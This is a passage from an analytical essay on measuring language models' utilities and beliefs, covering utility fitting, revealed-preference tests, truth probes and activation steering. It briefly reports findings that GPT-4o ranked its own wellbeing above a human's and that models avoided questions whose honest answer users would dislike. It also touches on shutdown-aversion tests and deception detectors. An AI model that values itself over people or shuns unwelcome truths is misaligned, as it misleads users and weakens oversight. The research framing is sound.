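Lotteries are a better check on the distances between utilities, as the coin toss was in Ramsey's method. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, an even chance of $100 should have a utility of 0.5. Squaring every utility would preserve the order, but the lottery would then have a utility of 0.25, while the average utility of its prizes would still be 0.5. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility to each lottery and compared it with the average utility of its prizes. The gap tended to be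 smaller in models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.91 when the prompt gave the chances and −0.77 when the models had to judge the chances themselves, as with an election. These correlations are the study's best evidence that the distances are meaningful, though they don't show how small the gap became.

The models' free-form answers also partly matched their fitted utilities. When asked questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

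### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues also estimated how much of one good a model would trade for another. For each good X, such as lives saved in a particular country, they fitted a curve to the utility of N units:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

Mazeika and colleagues treated two amounts as worth the same if their utilities were equal. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

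The ratios need not reflect very strong preferences, because the logarithm can produce a large ratio from a small difference in utility. If a is 0.1 for both countries and every variance is 0.5, a rate of ten to one requires a utility difference of only 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23, between saving equal numbers of people from each country. With that difference, the model would choose to save people from the favoured country 59% of the time.

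The wording of the options also affects the result. An option might say that 500 people from one country survive a terminal illness, without saying what happens to the people in the other option. A model could read the two options as pieces of news and prefer the more surprising good news. When a critic reran the experiment and spelled out who would die under each option, GPT-4o's exchange rate fell from 6.2 to 1.7 American lives per Japanese life, but its ranking of the countries stayed the same.

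Defenders reply that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so their utilities can differ. This is a fair defence of the model's coherence, but if the original question measured the value of a piece of news, it did not measure the value of a life.

Mazeika and colleagues did test smaller changes. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated after changes to punctuation, option labels and the phrasing of the question, and even when pages of software code came first. But a high correlation mostly reflects the large differences between outcomes, so the small differences that determine an exchange rate can change a good deal without lowering the correlation much.

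### When a model picks whatever comes first

Suppose a language model must choose between a trip to the coast and a trip to the mountains. It picks the coast 90% of the time when the coast comes first, and 10% of the time when the mountains come first. The average is 50%, so the Thurstonian model gives the two trips the same mean utility. A language model that picked each trip half the time in either order would get the same result.

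The model may be indifferent between the trips and break the tie by the order in which they are listed. It may find them incomparable, as Ana found careers in law and music. Or it may have no attitude to either trip and just tend to answer "A".

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models use position to express indifference when a prompt forces them to choose. In their example, GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It takes the money in both orders if the sum rises to $10,000, and it takes the car if the sum falls to $1,000. They also found that utilities fitted to the average of both orders predicted new choices better across a wide range of models.

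The example shows that GPT-4o isn't just responding to the letter, at least for cars and money, but it doesn't show that the model is indifferent at $3,000. If it were, adding $100 should make it choose the money. If it kept answering "A" from $2,000 to $8,000, its preference would look incomplete instead. The better predictions don't settle this either, because averaging turns an order effect into a 50% preference whichever explanation is right.

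A strong habit of picking the first option could also hide a real but slight preference. Suppose the habit adds 2.2 to the log odds of whichever option comes first, so that a model with no preference would pick that option with odds of about 9 to 1. If the model also has a slight preference for the coast, worth 0.5, it will pick the coast 94% of the time when the coast comes first and 15% of the time when it comes second. The average is 55%, but without the habit the model would pick the coast 62% of the time, so averaging the percentages understates the preference. Averaging the log odds, 2.7 and −1.7, gives the correct value of 0.5.

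A version of the small-improvement test could distinguish between the explanations. An experimenter would improve one option in steps and track the log odds of the model choosing it, with the options presented in each order. If the model has an exact preference obscured by a habit, the log odds should change steadily. If the options are incomparable, the log odds should change only after a large improvement. If the model has no attitude to the options, the log odds should never change.

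Models often choose neutral answers when offered them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) added "equal preference" and "depends" to the options in questions about values. When asked to state their preferences, 24 models gave one of these answers in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Some mostly chose "depends", which might mean that the values are incomparable or that the question leaves out something important. Either way, a forced choice would have recorded a preference that the model did not express when it had a neutral option.

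Noise and the order of the options don't account for all the inconsistency. If a model picks x over y 80% of the time and y over z 70% of the time, we would expect it to pick x over z at least 80% of the time. This rule is called strong stochastic transitivity. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that violations remained even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same, and that several orderings together predicted choices better than one. This result would fit a set of utility functions like the one Levi allows, but it would also fit a model that attends to different considerations in different runs and has one clear order of preference in each.

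### Reading utilities from token probabilities

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tried to observe utilities directly. They start from the fact that sampling a token with the softmax formula gives the same probabilities as adding random noise from a certain distribution to every logit and picking the highest total. Economists have long described people's choices in this way, with utilities in place of logits, but they have to infer the utilities from the choices, whereas researchers can read the logits of an open model.

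This fact holds for every token a language model produces, including the "Fincher" that follows "David", so it can't show that logits express preferences. Buchanan and Foster therefore add some conditions. The model must give its choice as a single token, and the logit u of each option must be related to its utility V by

u = κ × V + ζ

where ζ is the same for all the options in a prompt. The multiplier κ must stay the same from one prompt to the next, or a difference of one logit would mean a strong preference in one prompt and a weak one in another. The choices must also pass tests of consistency.

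The researchers had 12 models choose between investment portfolios without reasoning first. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures its risk. The researchers measured the preferences of the seven open models from their logits, and those of the five commercial models mostly from repeated answers. The table gives four models' scores on four of the six tests, where 1 is perfect.

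| Model | Treats identical portfolios alike | Prefers higher return with lower risk | Transitivity | Ignores a clearly worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.920 |

When the two portfolios were identical, GPT-4o favoured one label more than 99% of the time on average. There is no reason to prefer one of two identical portfolios, so models evidently can pick by position when they are indifferent, which supports part of Mazeika and colleagues' reply. But models may also pick by position when they do have a preference.

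Adding a third option produced stronger evidence against the idea that preferences have a definite strength. Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio with a worse return and worse risk than either of the original two, so it should have made no difference. GPT-4o's score of 0.301 means that the odds between the original two changed by a factor of about 5.6, enough to turn an even choice into an 85% preference. If the model already picks one portfolio 99.9% of the time, a change of that size hardly affects its choices. Buchanan and Foster therefore conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not.

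They also estimated how much each model dislikes risk, using the formula

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. All 12 models had a positive β, which means they were averse to risk, but the values ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 11% and 30%. With GPT-4o's β of 0.007, the safer portfolio has a utility of 5.0 and the riskier one 3.9. With GPT-4o mini's β of 0.004, the figures are 5.5 and 6.9, so the two models should tend to choose differently.

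These estimates are useful to anyone who lets a model invest, but it is less clear that they measure what the model wants. A model has no savings, so it may be answering as a sensible investor would. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends treating such tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence of a stable utility function. That seems right for the exact value of β, but the models' perfect scores for preferring higher return with lower risk would be hard to explain if the models had no order of preference at all.

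Models can also be inconsistent when they judge how strongly someone else wants things. If a person would pay $50 for headphones and $30 for a lamp, $20 should compensate them for swapping the headphones for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that no single utility function could faithfully summarise models' judgments of this kind.

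### Choices with consequences

The models that Mazeika and colleagues tested neither gained nor lost anything by their answers. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which appear in choices with real consequences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied this distinction to language models by comparing the general principles they endorsed with their decisions in concrete scenarios. But as Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Revealed Preferences*, deciding whether to divert an imaginary trolley is still answering a hypothetical question.

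One study had 20 models actually do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model could do a certain amount of a task or twice as much. The tasks were either tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, or creative, such as inventing crossword clues. When the output was the same length, models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They almost always preferred questions designed to elicit the kind of thing models write when free to write anything, and they avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't like. Models would typically choose the most popular type of question over the least popular about 97% of the time.

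More capable models also had fewer cycles in their preferences. For questions, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67, and it weakened only slightly, to −0.60, when Wang and colleagues excluded models with a strong position bias. In a third experiment, with tasks from various occupations, no clear trend remained after the same exclusion. The coherence of a model's preferences may therefore depend on what it is choosing between.

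Having the model do the task it chooses gives the choice a consequence, but that consequence matters to the model only if it minds doing the task, which is what's in question. A ranking of tasks also doesn't measure how strongly the model prefers one to another. A better test would offer the model a choice between writing a fixed number of metaphors and sorting a varying number of words, and find the number of words at which its choice switches.

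Developers interested in their models' welfare have run similar tests. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic has reported revealed preferences for several Claude models in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. The tests covered how harmless, helpful, difficult and urgent a task was, and how much agency it gave the model. The results are limited to Claude models and leave out many other things a model might care about.

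Other experiments test how much of one thing a model will give up for another. In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points, but picking 3 also brings a period of shutdown, with its length rated from 0 to 10. The rating at which the model gives up the third point would show how much it minds shutdown compared with losing a point. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) similarly offered coins as an alternative to letters on subjects a model had said it liked. It found that the content of the letters influenced at least some models, and described the results as a proof of concept. Both designs have the same problem as the ten-dollar bet, because we don't know what a point or a coin is worth to a model. A model might also not believe that anyone will shut it down.

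Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted Thurstonian utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94% of new choices on average. They then told each model that it was competing, for example to write the best essay, and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model won. One version used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. Judges compared the work from the two versions without knowing which was which.

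| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Asking the models to try harder improved their work, so they could evidently do better. But the prospect of a preferred outcome had no detectable effect, even when that outcome was saving 1,000 lives. Reasoning before writing made no difference on the essays, the only task where the researchers tried it.

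One explanation is that the models didn't believe a sponsor would pay. But they did worse work when the sponsor would fund something harmful, which is some evidence that they did believe it, though training may have made them respond badly to any mention of harm. If the models believed the offer, the fitted utilities don't describe desires in Stalnaker's sense, because the models weren't disposed to bring about the outcomes they ranked highly.

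Effort may be a poor measure of a model's preferences. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which preferences predicted a model's donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well it performed tasks. However, *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models persisted for different lengths of time in a task that would lead to a donation, depending on who would receive it. Models may be able to vary their persistence more easily than the quality of an essay, or they may have found the donation in this study more believable.

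Even where preferences affect behaviour, their strength can change with the setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight models gave to a partner's payoff and to the environment. Both weights were higher when inferred from standard questionnaire-style choices than when inferred from strategic games. From the questionnaire alone, we would overestimate how much a model would give up for its partner in a game.

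### Why desires are harder to ascribe than beliefs

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) says that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps us work out the third. If a dog goes to a cupboard, we infer that it thinks there is food inside, because we already know that it wants food. Biologists can usually begin with the drives they call the "four Fs": feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating.

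A language model has no such list. Smith and colleagues consider the suggestion that it wants to reduce its training loss, the measure of error that training minimises. They compare this to saying that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. Selection for fitness may explain how the animal came to be as it is, but the animal doesn't think about it. So when a model acts, we often don't know what it wants or believes, and we have to infer both from a single action.

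To assign beliefs to a model, an interpreter can at least apply Lewis's principle of charity and start from the model's evidence. The interpreter has no similar basis for deciding what a system without a body, a lifespan or a livelihood ought to want.

Besides the user's requests, a model's goals come from its training, which gives it general tendencies such as being helpful, and from the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company deploying it adds before the conversation. Suppose a travel site's system prompt tells a model to favour partner hotels, and the user asks for a cheap room. The model recommends a partner hotel at $110 over a similar hotel at $100. If we raise the partner's price and the model switches at $130, we could say it values the partnership at $30. But if a stronger instruction from the site raised the switching point to $160, the number would reflect the instruction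 at least as much as the model.

Experiments confirm that instructions can change what a model appears to want. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted separate utilities to the same language model as an ordinary assistant and under six personas, including a slacker and a mathematician. No two sets had a correlation above 0.51. Mazeika and colleagues found that correlations between the utilities of simulated politicians ranged from 0.13, for Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, to 0.98, for Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. An interpreter could treat each persona as a separate agent, as with Aura and the assistant, but the strengths of its preferences would then hold only while the persona lasted.

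The developer's training goals are a reasonable place to start looking for the missing drives, but a list of them would leave out some of a model's preferences and wouldn't show how strong the others were. Wang and colleagues found that models preferred questions where an answer could be very helpful and avoided those where it could do harm, as developers intend. The models also disliked tedious work, which users often want done, and real-estate tasks, which developers have no obvious reason to discourage.

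A more promising approach is to measure beliefs first and then estimate utilities, as *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* does. This partly solves the problem, but the models in that study fell short of maximising expected utility, so the estimates describe their choices only approximately.

### Do agents on long tasks supply what is missing?

Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may be easier to interpret than chatbots, because an agent that writes software or makes purchases can act against what it says.

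Agents also have to make trade-offs over time. Suppose an agent must finish a report but can keep rechecking its figures. Each check takes ten minutes, and the agent stops when another check would reduce the chance of an error by less than four percentage points. It treats ten minutes as worth a four-point reduction, so at that rate, avoiding an error that would otherwise be certain would be worth 250 minutes. If the agent could also pay for faster checks or hand in a shorter report, we could test whether the same rate predicted those choices. Because all these choices could occur in one run, we wouldn't have to assume that separate instances share the same desires.

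The evidence so far is limited. Wang and colleagues gave models free time with a web browser and other tools. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. These differences may reflect preferences, but the sessions ended after ten turns and the models gave up nothing to pursue these interests. The donation experiment comes closer to measuring strength, because persistence uses up steps. To find an exchange rate between steps and donations, researchers would have to vary the size of the donation and count the extra steps a model takes for each increase.

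An agent's behaviour in longer tasks also has more possible explanations. An agent might keep checking its work because an early instruction told it to be careful, because training rewarded thoroughness, or because it has forgotten that it already checked. Smith and colleagues warn that this can make natural behaviour harder to explain than behaviour in a simple experiment. If an agent writes down a priority at the start and follows it for hours, its consistency could also come from the note.

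An interpretationist can accept a desire that came from someone else's request, like the travel agent's desire to find cheap hotels. The agent writing the report could therefore have a definite exchange rate between time and accuracy for the length of one job. To test whether the model has a rate of its own, researchers could vary the system prompt and the user's request separately, and include jobs where neither mentions time or accuracy. If, across many such jobs, the agent still gave up about 250 minutes to avoid an error, the rate would belong to the model, unlike the $30 for the partner hotel.

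## Can a model's internal states settle what its behaviour leaves open?

Even a long record of choices can fit several combinations of belief and desire, and someone interpreting a person usually has little other evidence. Researchers studying an open language model can also read every activation, change some of them, and rerun the same conversation to see what changes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think this access helps make up for weak behavioural evidence. An economist can pay people by a rule that earns them most, on average, if they report their real credences, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for beliefs inside the network.

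### What a probe detects

A probe is a small program, separate from the language model, that predicts some property of the input from the model's activations alone. To build a probe for truth, researchers run thousands of sentences such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" through the model and record the activations in one layer at the last word. They label each sentence true or false and train the probe to predict the label from those activations. The probe's output is a number from 0 to 1, so it can look like the model's credence.

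Probes can find real structure in a model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, with no description of the board. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the network's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. That alone doesn't show that the network used the information, but Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that when researchers altered the activations so that a black piece would read as white, the network's moves suited the altered board better than the real one.

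A truth probe learns to predict labels, and its predictions can be accurate without matching what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices using tips from an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster does very well by reversing every tip, but the forecasts are not the uncle's opinions. The same can happen with degrees of belief. Suppose a model is overconfident, and some internal state has a strength of 0.9 for a group of claims of which only 60% are true. A probe trained to minimise its errors will learn to output about 0.6 for that group, which is a good estimate of how often the claims are true but not of how sure the model is.

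### Early tests and what followed

Levinstein and Herrmann tested two early kinds of truth probe on LLaMA 30B, a model from 2023. The first kind, designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, learns from labelled sentences. After training on other subjects, these probes classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. It was still only 53% to 60% after further training that included the original statements and some negated ones about companies. The probes had apparently learned a feature that accompanied truth in simple affirmative sentences.

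The other method, from Collin Burns and colleagues, uses no labels. It trains a probe to give a sentence and its negation numbers that add up to 1. To stop the probe from always giving both sentences 0.5, it adds a penalty equal to the square of the smaller number. The penalty is 0.16 for readings of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.0001 for readings of 0.99 and 0.01. The method therefore pushes every reading towards an extreme, whatever the model's credence. In these tests it was right only 50% to 57% of the time, where 50% is chance, usually because the probes had learned to detect which sentence contained the negation.

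Later probes have done better. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reviews work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that sufficiently large models separate true statements from false ones along a direction in activation space. Probes for this direction worked on new datasets, and shifting the activations changed whether a model treated a statement as true. Lennart Bürger and colleagues then found two directions, one that follows truth in general and one that also depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. This would explain the early failures, because a probe trained only on affirmative sentences cannot distinguish the two directions. The probes that Dies and colleagues used in 2026 gave probabilities that needed only small adjustments to become coherent. Friedman and Duede still see no consensus on whether models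 have beliefs.

Even a better probe might track a property that usually accompanies truth instead of truth itself. Probes have to be trained on sentences whose truth or falsity nobody disputes, and among these, the true ones are almost always the ones that are widely believed or easy to confirm online. Requiring coherent probabilities doesn't rule out such properties, because the probabilities that a claim is "true and widely believed" and that it is "false or not widely believed" also add up to 1. Researchers can include well-established facts that most people get wrong, but they can't separate truth from every property that resembles it.

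### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They accept that on many accounts a believer needs no such representation, but think the standards suit systems whose internal states are easier to examine than their behaviour. They give separate versions of accuracy and coherence for all-or-nothing beliefs and for credences. Uniformity and use also have natural graded versions.

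| Standard | For a true-or-false belief | For a credence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Most claims that the state marks as true are true, on subjects the model should know | The numbers score well under a rule that rewards honest probabilities |
| Coherence | The claims marked as true are consistent, and rewording makes no difference | The numbers obey the probability axioms, and rewording makes no difference |
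| Uniformity | One way of reading the state works across subjects | A given number also means the same strength of belief in every subject |
| Use | Switching the state from true to false changes the output in a fitting way | Changing the state by degrees changes the model's readiness to act by degrees |

Accuracy on settled facts can't show whether an internal state is graded or only marks each claim true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann suggested a more useful test, in which researchers tell the model that an urn holds six yellow balls and four purple ones, then read its state for "The ball drawn is purple". A graded state should give about 0.4. Even this result might show only that the model believes the chance is 40%, not that it believes anything to degree 0.4.

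Coherence can do more to fix a probe's scale, but only if the test goes beyond a claim and its negation. Suppose a probe gives 0.73 to the claim that the bridge opened before 1900 and 0.27 to its negation. Squaring the odds changes these readings to 0.88 and 0.12, which also add up to 1, and leaves all claims in the same order, so negations can't show which scale is right. A set of three rival claims can distinguish the two scales. If the probe gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the three engineers who might have designed the bridge, squaring the odds gives 0.5, 0.155 and 0.059, which add up to only 0.714. A probe that stayed coherent over many such sets would give some reason to take its numbers seriously as well as its ordering.

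We can't compare degrees without uniformity, though uniformity doesn't show that a state is graded. If researchers need one probe for geography and another for medicine, a reading of 0.73 from each doesn't necessarily mean that the model is equally sure of both claims. This would be less of a problem for true-or-false beliefs, since each probe could still sort claims in its own subject into true and false. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as partly a matter of convenience and expect that better methods could satisfy it even if a model represents different claims in different layers.

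The use requirement comes closest to capturing what makes a state a belief, and Yamin and colleagues' requirement that choices move steadily with reported probabilities is a behavioural version of it. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, researchers shift a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and check whether the model now recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain. That could reveal a true-or-false belief, but to reveal a credence they would have to shift the representation by different amounts and check whether the recommendation changed gradually. They would also need some idea of the model's goal, because an honest adviser and a deceptive one would give opposite advice based on the same belief.

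### Changing a model's confidence from inside

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports the most direct test of graded use. The researchers gave four models 1,000 four-choice factual questions. They recorded the token probability of each model's chosen answer, adjusted to match its success rate on other questions, and separately asked for a verbal confidence rating. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. GPT-4o declined 57% of the time, and did so more often when its earlier confidence was lower. It was equally likely to answer or decline when that confidence was about 77%. Confidence had about ten times the effect of question difficulty or the other predictors the researchers tried.

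To test for causation, they changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly favoured its best answer over declining and 25 on which the gap was small, and subtracted the average activations for the second group from those for the first. They then added this difference to the activations for 500 new questions, or subtracted it, at several strengths. Without any change, Gemma declined 28% of the questions. At the greatest strength, subtracting the difference to lower confidence raised this to 66.5%, and adding it to raise confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Intermediate strengths produced intermediate rates. This is good evidence that a graded internal state affects what the model does.

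It is less clear that the state is a belief. The researchers attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from declining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. But their measure of the shift included the probability of the option to decline, and Gemma always picked the most probable option. A large enough shift on this measure is therefore a change of choice, so we can't infer from the 67% whether the push changed the model's degree of belief in its answer or its willingness to answer.

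In a further experiment, the researchers told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. An agent with a credence of 0.8 in its answer should answer at any threshold below 80%. When GPT-4o's measured confidence was 80%, it was as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. A one-point rise in its confidence offset a 1.8-point rise in the threshold, compared with 1.05 points for DeepSeek. Confidence guided the models' decisions, but GPT-4o's measured confidence did not affect them as an exact credence would.

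### Confidence in a claim or in being right?

The researchers define confidence as an internal estimate of the probability that a decision is correct. For a single answer, this can amount to a credence in a proposition. If a model answers that the bridge opened in 1883, its answer is correct exactly when the bridge opened in 1883. But when the answer changes, confidence is no longer a credence in the same proposition. Suppose one run of a model leans towards "yes, the bridge opened before 1900" and another towards "no". Raising the model's credence that the bridge opened before 1900 would make the first run surer of its answer and the second less sure, whereas raising its confidence in being right would make both runs surer of their opposite answers.

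The pattern added to Gemma's activations seems to work in the latter way. The researchers built it from questions about many different subjects, with the chosen answers spread across the four positions, and adding it raised the average probability of the leading answer on new questions. It therefore can't represent a specific claim such as "the bridge opened before 1900". It may represent the chance of being right or a readiness to commit to an answer. Kumaran found that stated confidence tracks this readiness better than it tracks correctness.

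The same study also probed Gemma's activations. Just before Gemma answered, they predicted 58% of the variance in the token-based measure of confidence and 39% of the variance in the verbal ratings. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, they predicted almost none of either, so the model apparently forms this kind of confidence while comparing the options rather than simply retrieving it from memory. The activations also predicted much of the variance in each measure that the other measure could not explain, so the internal state may have several dimensions, with no single number underlying both measures.

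Other interventions target a specific claim. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited a network so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The network then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Unlike the confidence pattern, this edit had a definite content, but researchers did not measure its strength as they could the pattern's. To find a credence, they would have to strengthen one claim by a known amount. For example, if they strengthened the claim that the bridge is old, the model should pay somewhat more for a ticket on it, become somewhat less confident that the bridge was built in 1911, and keep its views about other bridges.

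### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers wants methods that recover both the content and the strength of a system's attitudes to propositions. He calls explaining a system through these attitudes "propositional interpretability". Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are active might have the goal of killing humans or of not killing them. His long-term aim is a "thought logger", a separate system that lists a model's attitudes as they change. In his example, the log of a chess player includes a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win.

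Current methods fall well short of settling what a model's behaviour leaves open. Chalmers notes that truth probes have no obvious extension to probabilities or goals. Another technique, the sparse autoencoder, describes a model's activations as a short list of active features. Researchers used it to find millions of interpretable features in one Claude model, but most stood for concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge, not for claims about it. A model's written reasoning contains claims, and sometimes probabilities, but it can be an inaccurate or incomplete account of what produced the answer.

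Desires are even harder than beliefs to measure from a model's internal states. Researchers can train a truth probe because they know whether statements such as "Tripoli is in Libya" are true, but they have no such labels for how much an agent wants to finish a report. They could use the agent's choices as labels, but the probe would then learn to predict choices, which depend on both desire and belief.

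*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises the deeper objection that there may be no unique log to recover if interpretationism is true. For the agent that flagged a possible bug, one log could record a low credence that there was a bug and a strong desire to catch bugs, while another could record a higher credence and a weaker desire. If both logs fit equally well, the choice between them reflects the interpreter's decisions rather than a fact about the agent. According to the abstract, we must either reject interpretationism or find stricter constraints on interpretation.

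Chalmers has a partial answer, because his logger would start from the whole computation as well as the behaviour. Suppose researchers find a state that affects whether the agent flags this bug. If the state is a belief that the bug is real, changing it should also alter what the agent bets on the bug and whether it advises delaying the release, whereas if it is a desire to catch bugs, changing it should alter how the agent treats every suspected bug. These tests would limit which beliefs and desires could be attributed to the agent, and an interpretationist could accept them because the evidence is still what the agent does.

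### Why internal methods need behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that internal methods can't identify attitudes without this kind of grounding. Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled for some practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. An engineer who thinks a bridge is probably modern might still plan repairs as if it were Victorian, because damaging a historic bridge would be a serious mistake. A state of acceptance could be accurate, coherent, present in many subjects and used in decisions, so it could meet all four standards. We distinguish it from belief by changing the situation, since belief should respond to evidence and not to the stakes alone, while acceptance can change with the stakes.

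This distinction matters for models because the probabilities that small models state can change when the prompt mentions the stakes, as Yamin and colleagues found. An internal reading could help distinguish the two, but only if researchers varied the stakes. If the reading stayed at 0.73 while the stated probability changed, the model might have a steady credence that its stated probabilities don't reflect. If the reading changed too, acceptance would be a better description.

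Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with research on electric fish, which sense objects through the electric fields they produce. Scientists had studied the fish's nervous systems using signals that covered the whole body. They had to watch the fish hunt to learn that such signals resemble communication from other fish, whereas signals from prey reach only a small part of the body. When they applied these narrower signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. Probes can miss things in a similar way. In the Othello network, labelling squares "black" or "white" gave very different results from labelling them "mine" or "yours".

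Friedman and Duede's argument is strong against treating a probe's reading as a belief by itself. It is weaker against experiments that change an internal state and measure the resulting choices, because these already include behaviour. Friedman and Duede accept that such tools can be valuable. But the experiment on Gemma tested only one kind of decision, so by their standard it would also need to cover other tasks, evidence and stakes.

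### A reading of 0.73

Suppose a probe reads 0.73 when a model considers whether a certain bridge opened before 1900, and a ticket pays one dollar if it did. The model buys the ticket at 65 cents or less and sells it at 80 cents or more. Between those prices it makes no settled choice, and its behaviour does not change at 73 cents.

If researchers changed the reading to 0.2 or 0.95 and the model's behaviour and reasoning stayed the same, the network would contain information about the bridge but not use it. The reading would not be a credence on either theory, since even representationalists require a belief to play a causal role.

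Suppose that lowering the reading to 0.3 makes the model sell at 50 cents and raising it to 0.95 makes it buy at 85, but changes between 0.65 and 0.8 do not affect its choices. If the state also represents the right claim and responds to evidence, a representationalist can conclude from this internal evidence that the model has a graded belief about the bridge, even when it has no choice to make about it. The representationalist could add that the belief's strength is exactly 0.73 and that later processing blurs its effect on choices.

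That number would need a defence, since a probe that squared the odds would give 0.88 for the same state. One scale could be preferable because its numbers are coherent across many sets of rival claims, or because they precisely match lotteries of known chance in other cases. Without a reason like these, the representationalist may know that the state has an exact strength but not which credence it amounts to.

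An interpretationist can accept everything the probe reveals about the network and still deny that the model's credence is exactly 0.73. The metal strip in an old thermostat has an exact curvature at every moment, but Dennett needs to attribute to the thermostat only the belief that the room is too cold or the belief that it isn't. Similarly, if the best interpretation of everything the model does or would do narrows its credence only to between 0.65 and 0.8, the model need not have an exact credence just because the network contains an exact number.

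The reading could still help the interpretationist predict how the model would behave in untested situations. Suppose the model abandons the claim after one doubtful guidebook entry in runs with readings near 0.66, but only after two in runs with readings near 0.79. The reading would then predict behaviour that the ticket prices did not, and the best interpretation might include a narrower range of credences. Lewis, unlike Dennett, could also use a state's causal role to choose between two otherwise equally good interpretations.

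A probe that reads a model's activations also measures only one run at a time. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from lasting ones, which it would encode in its weights. The probe could therefore find the credence of one instance without finding a credence of the model as a whole.
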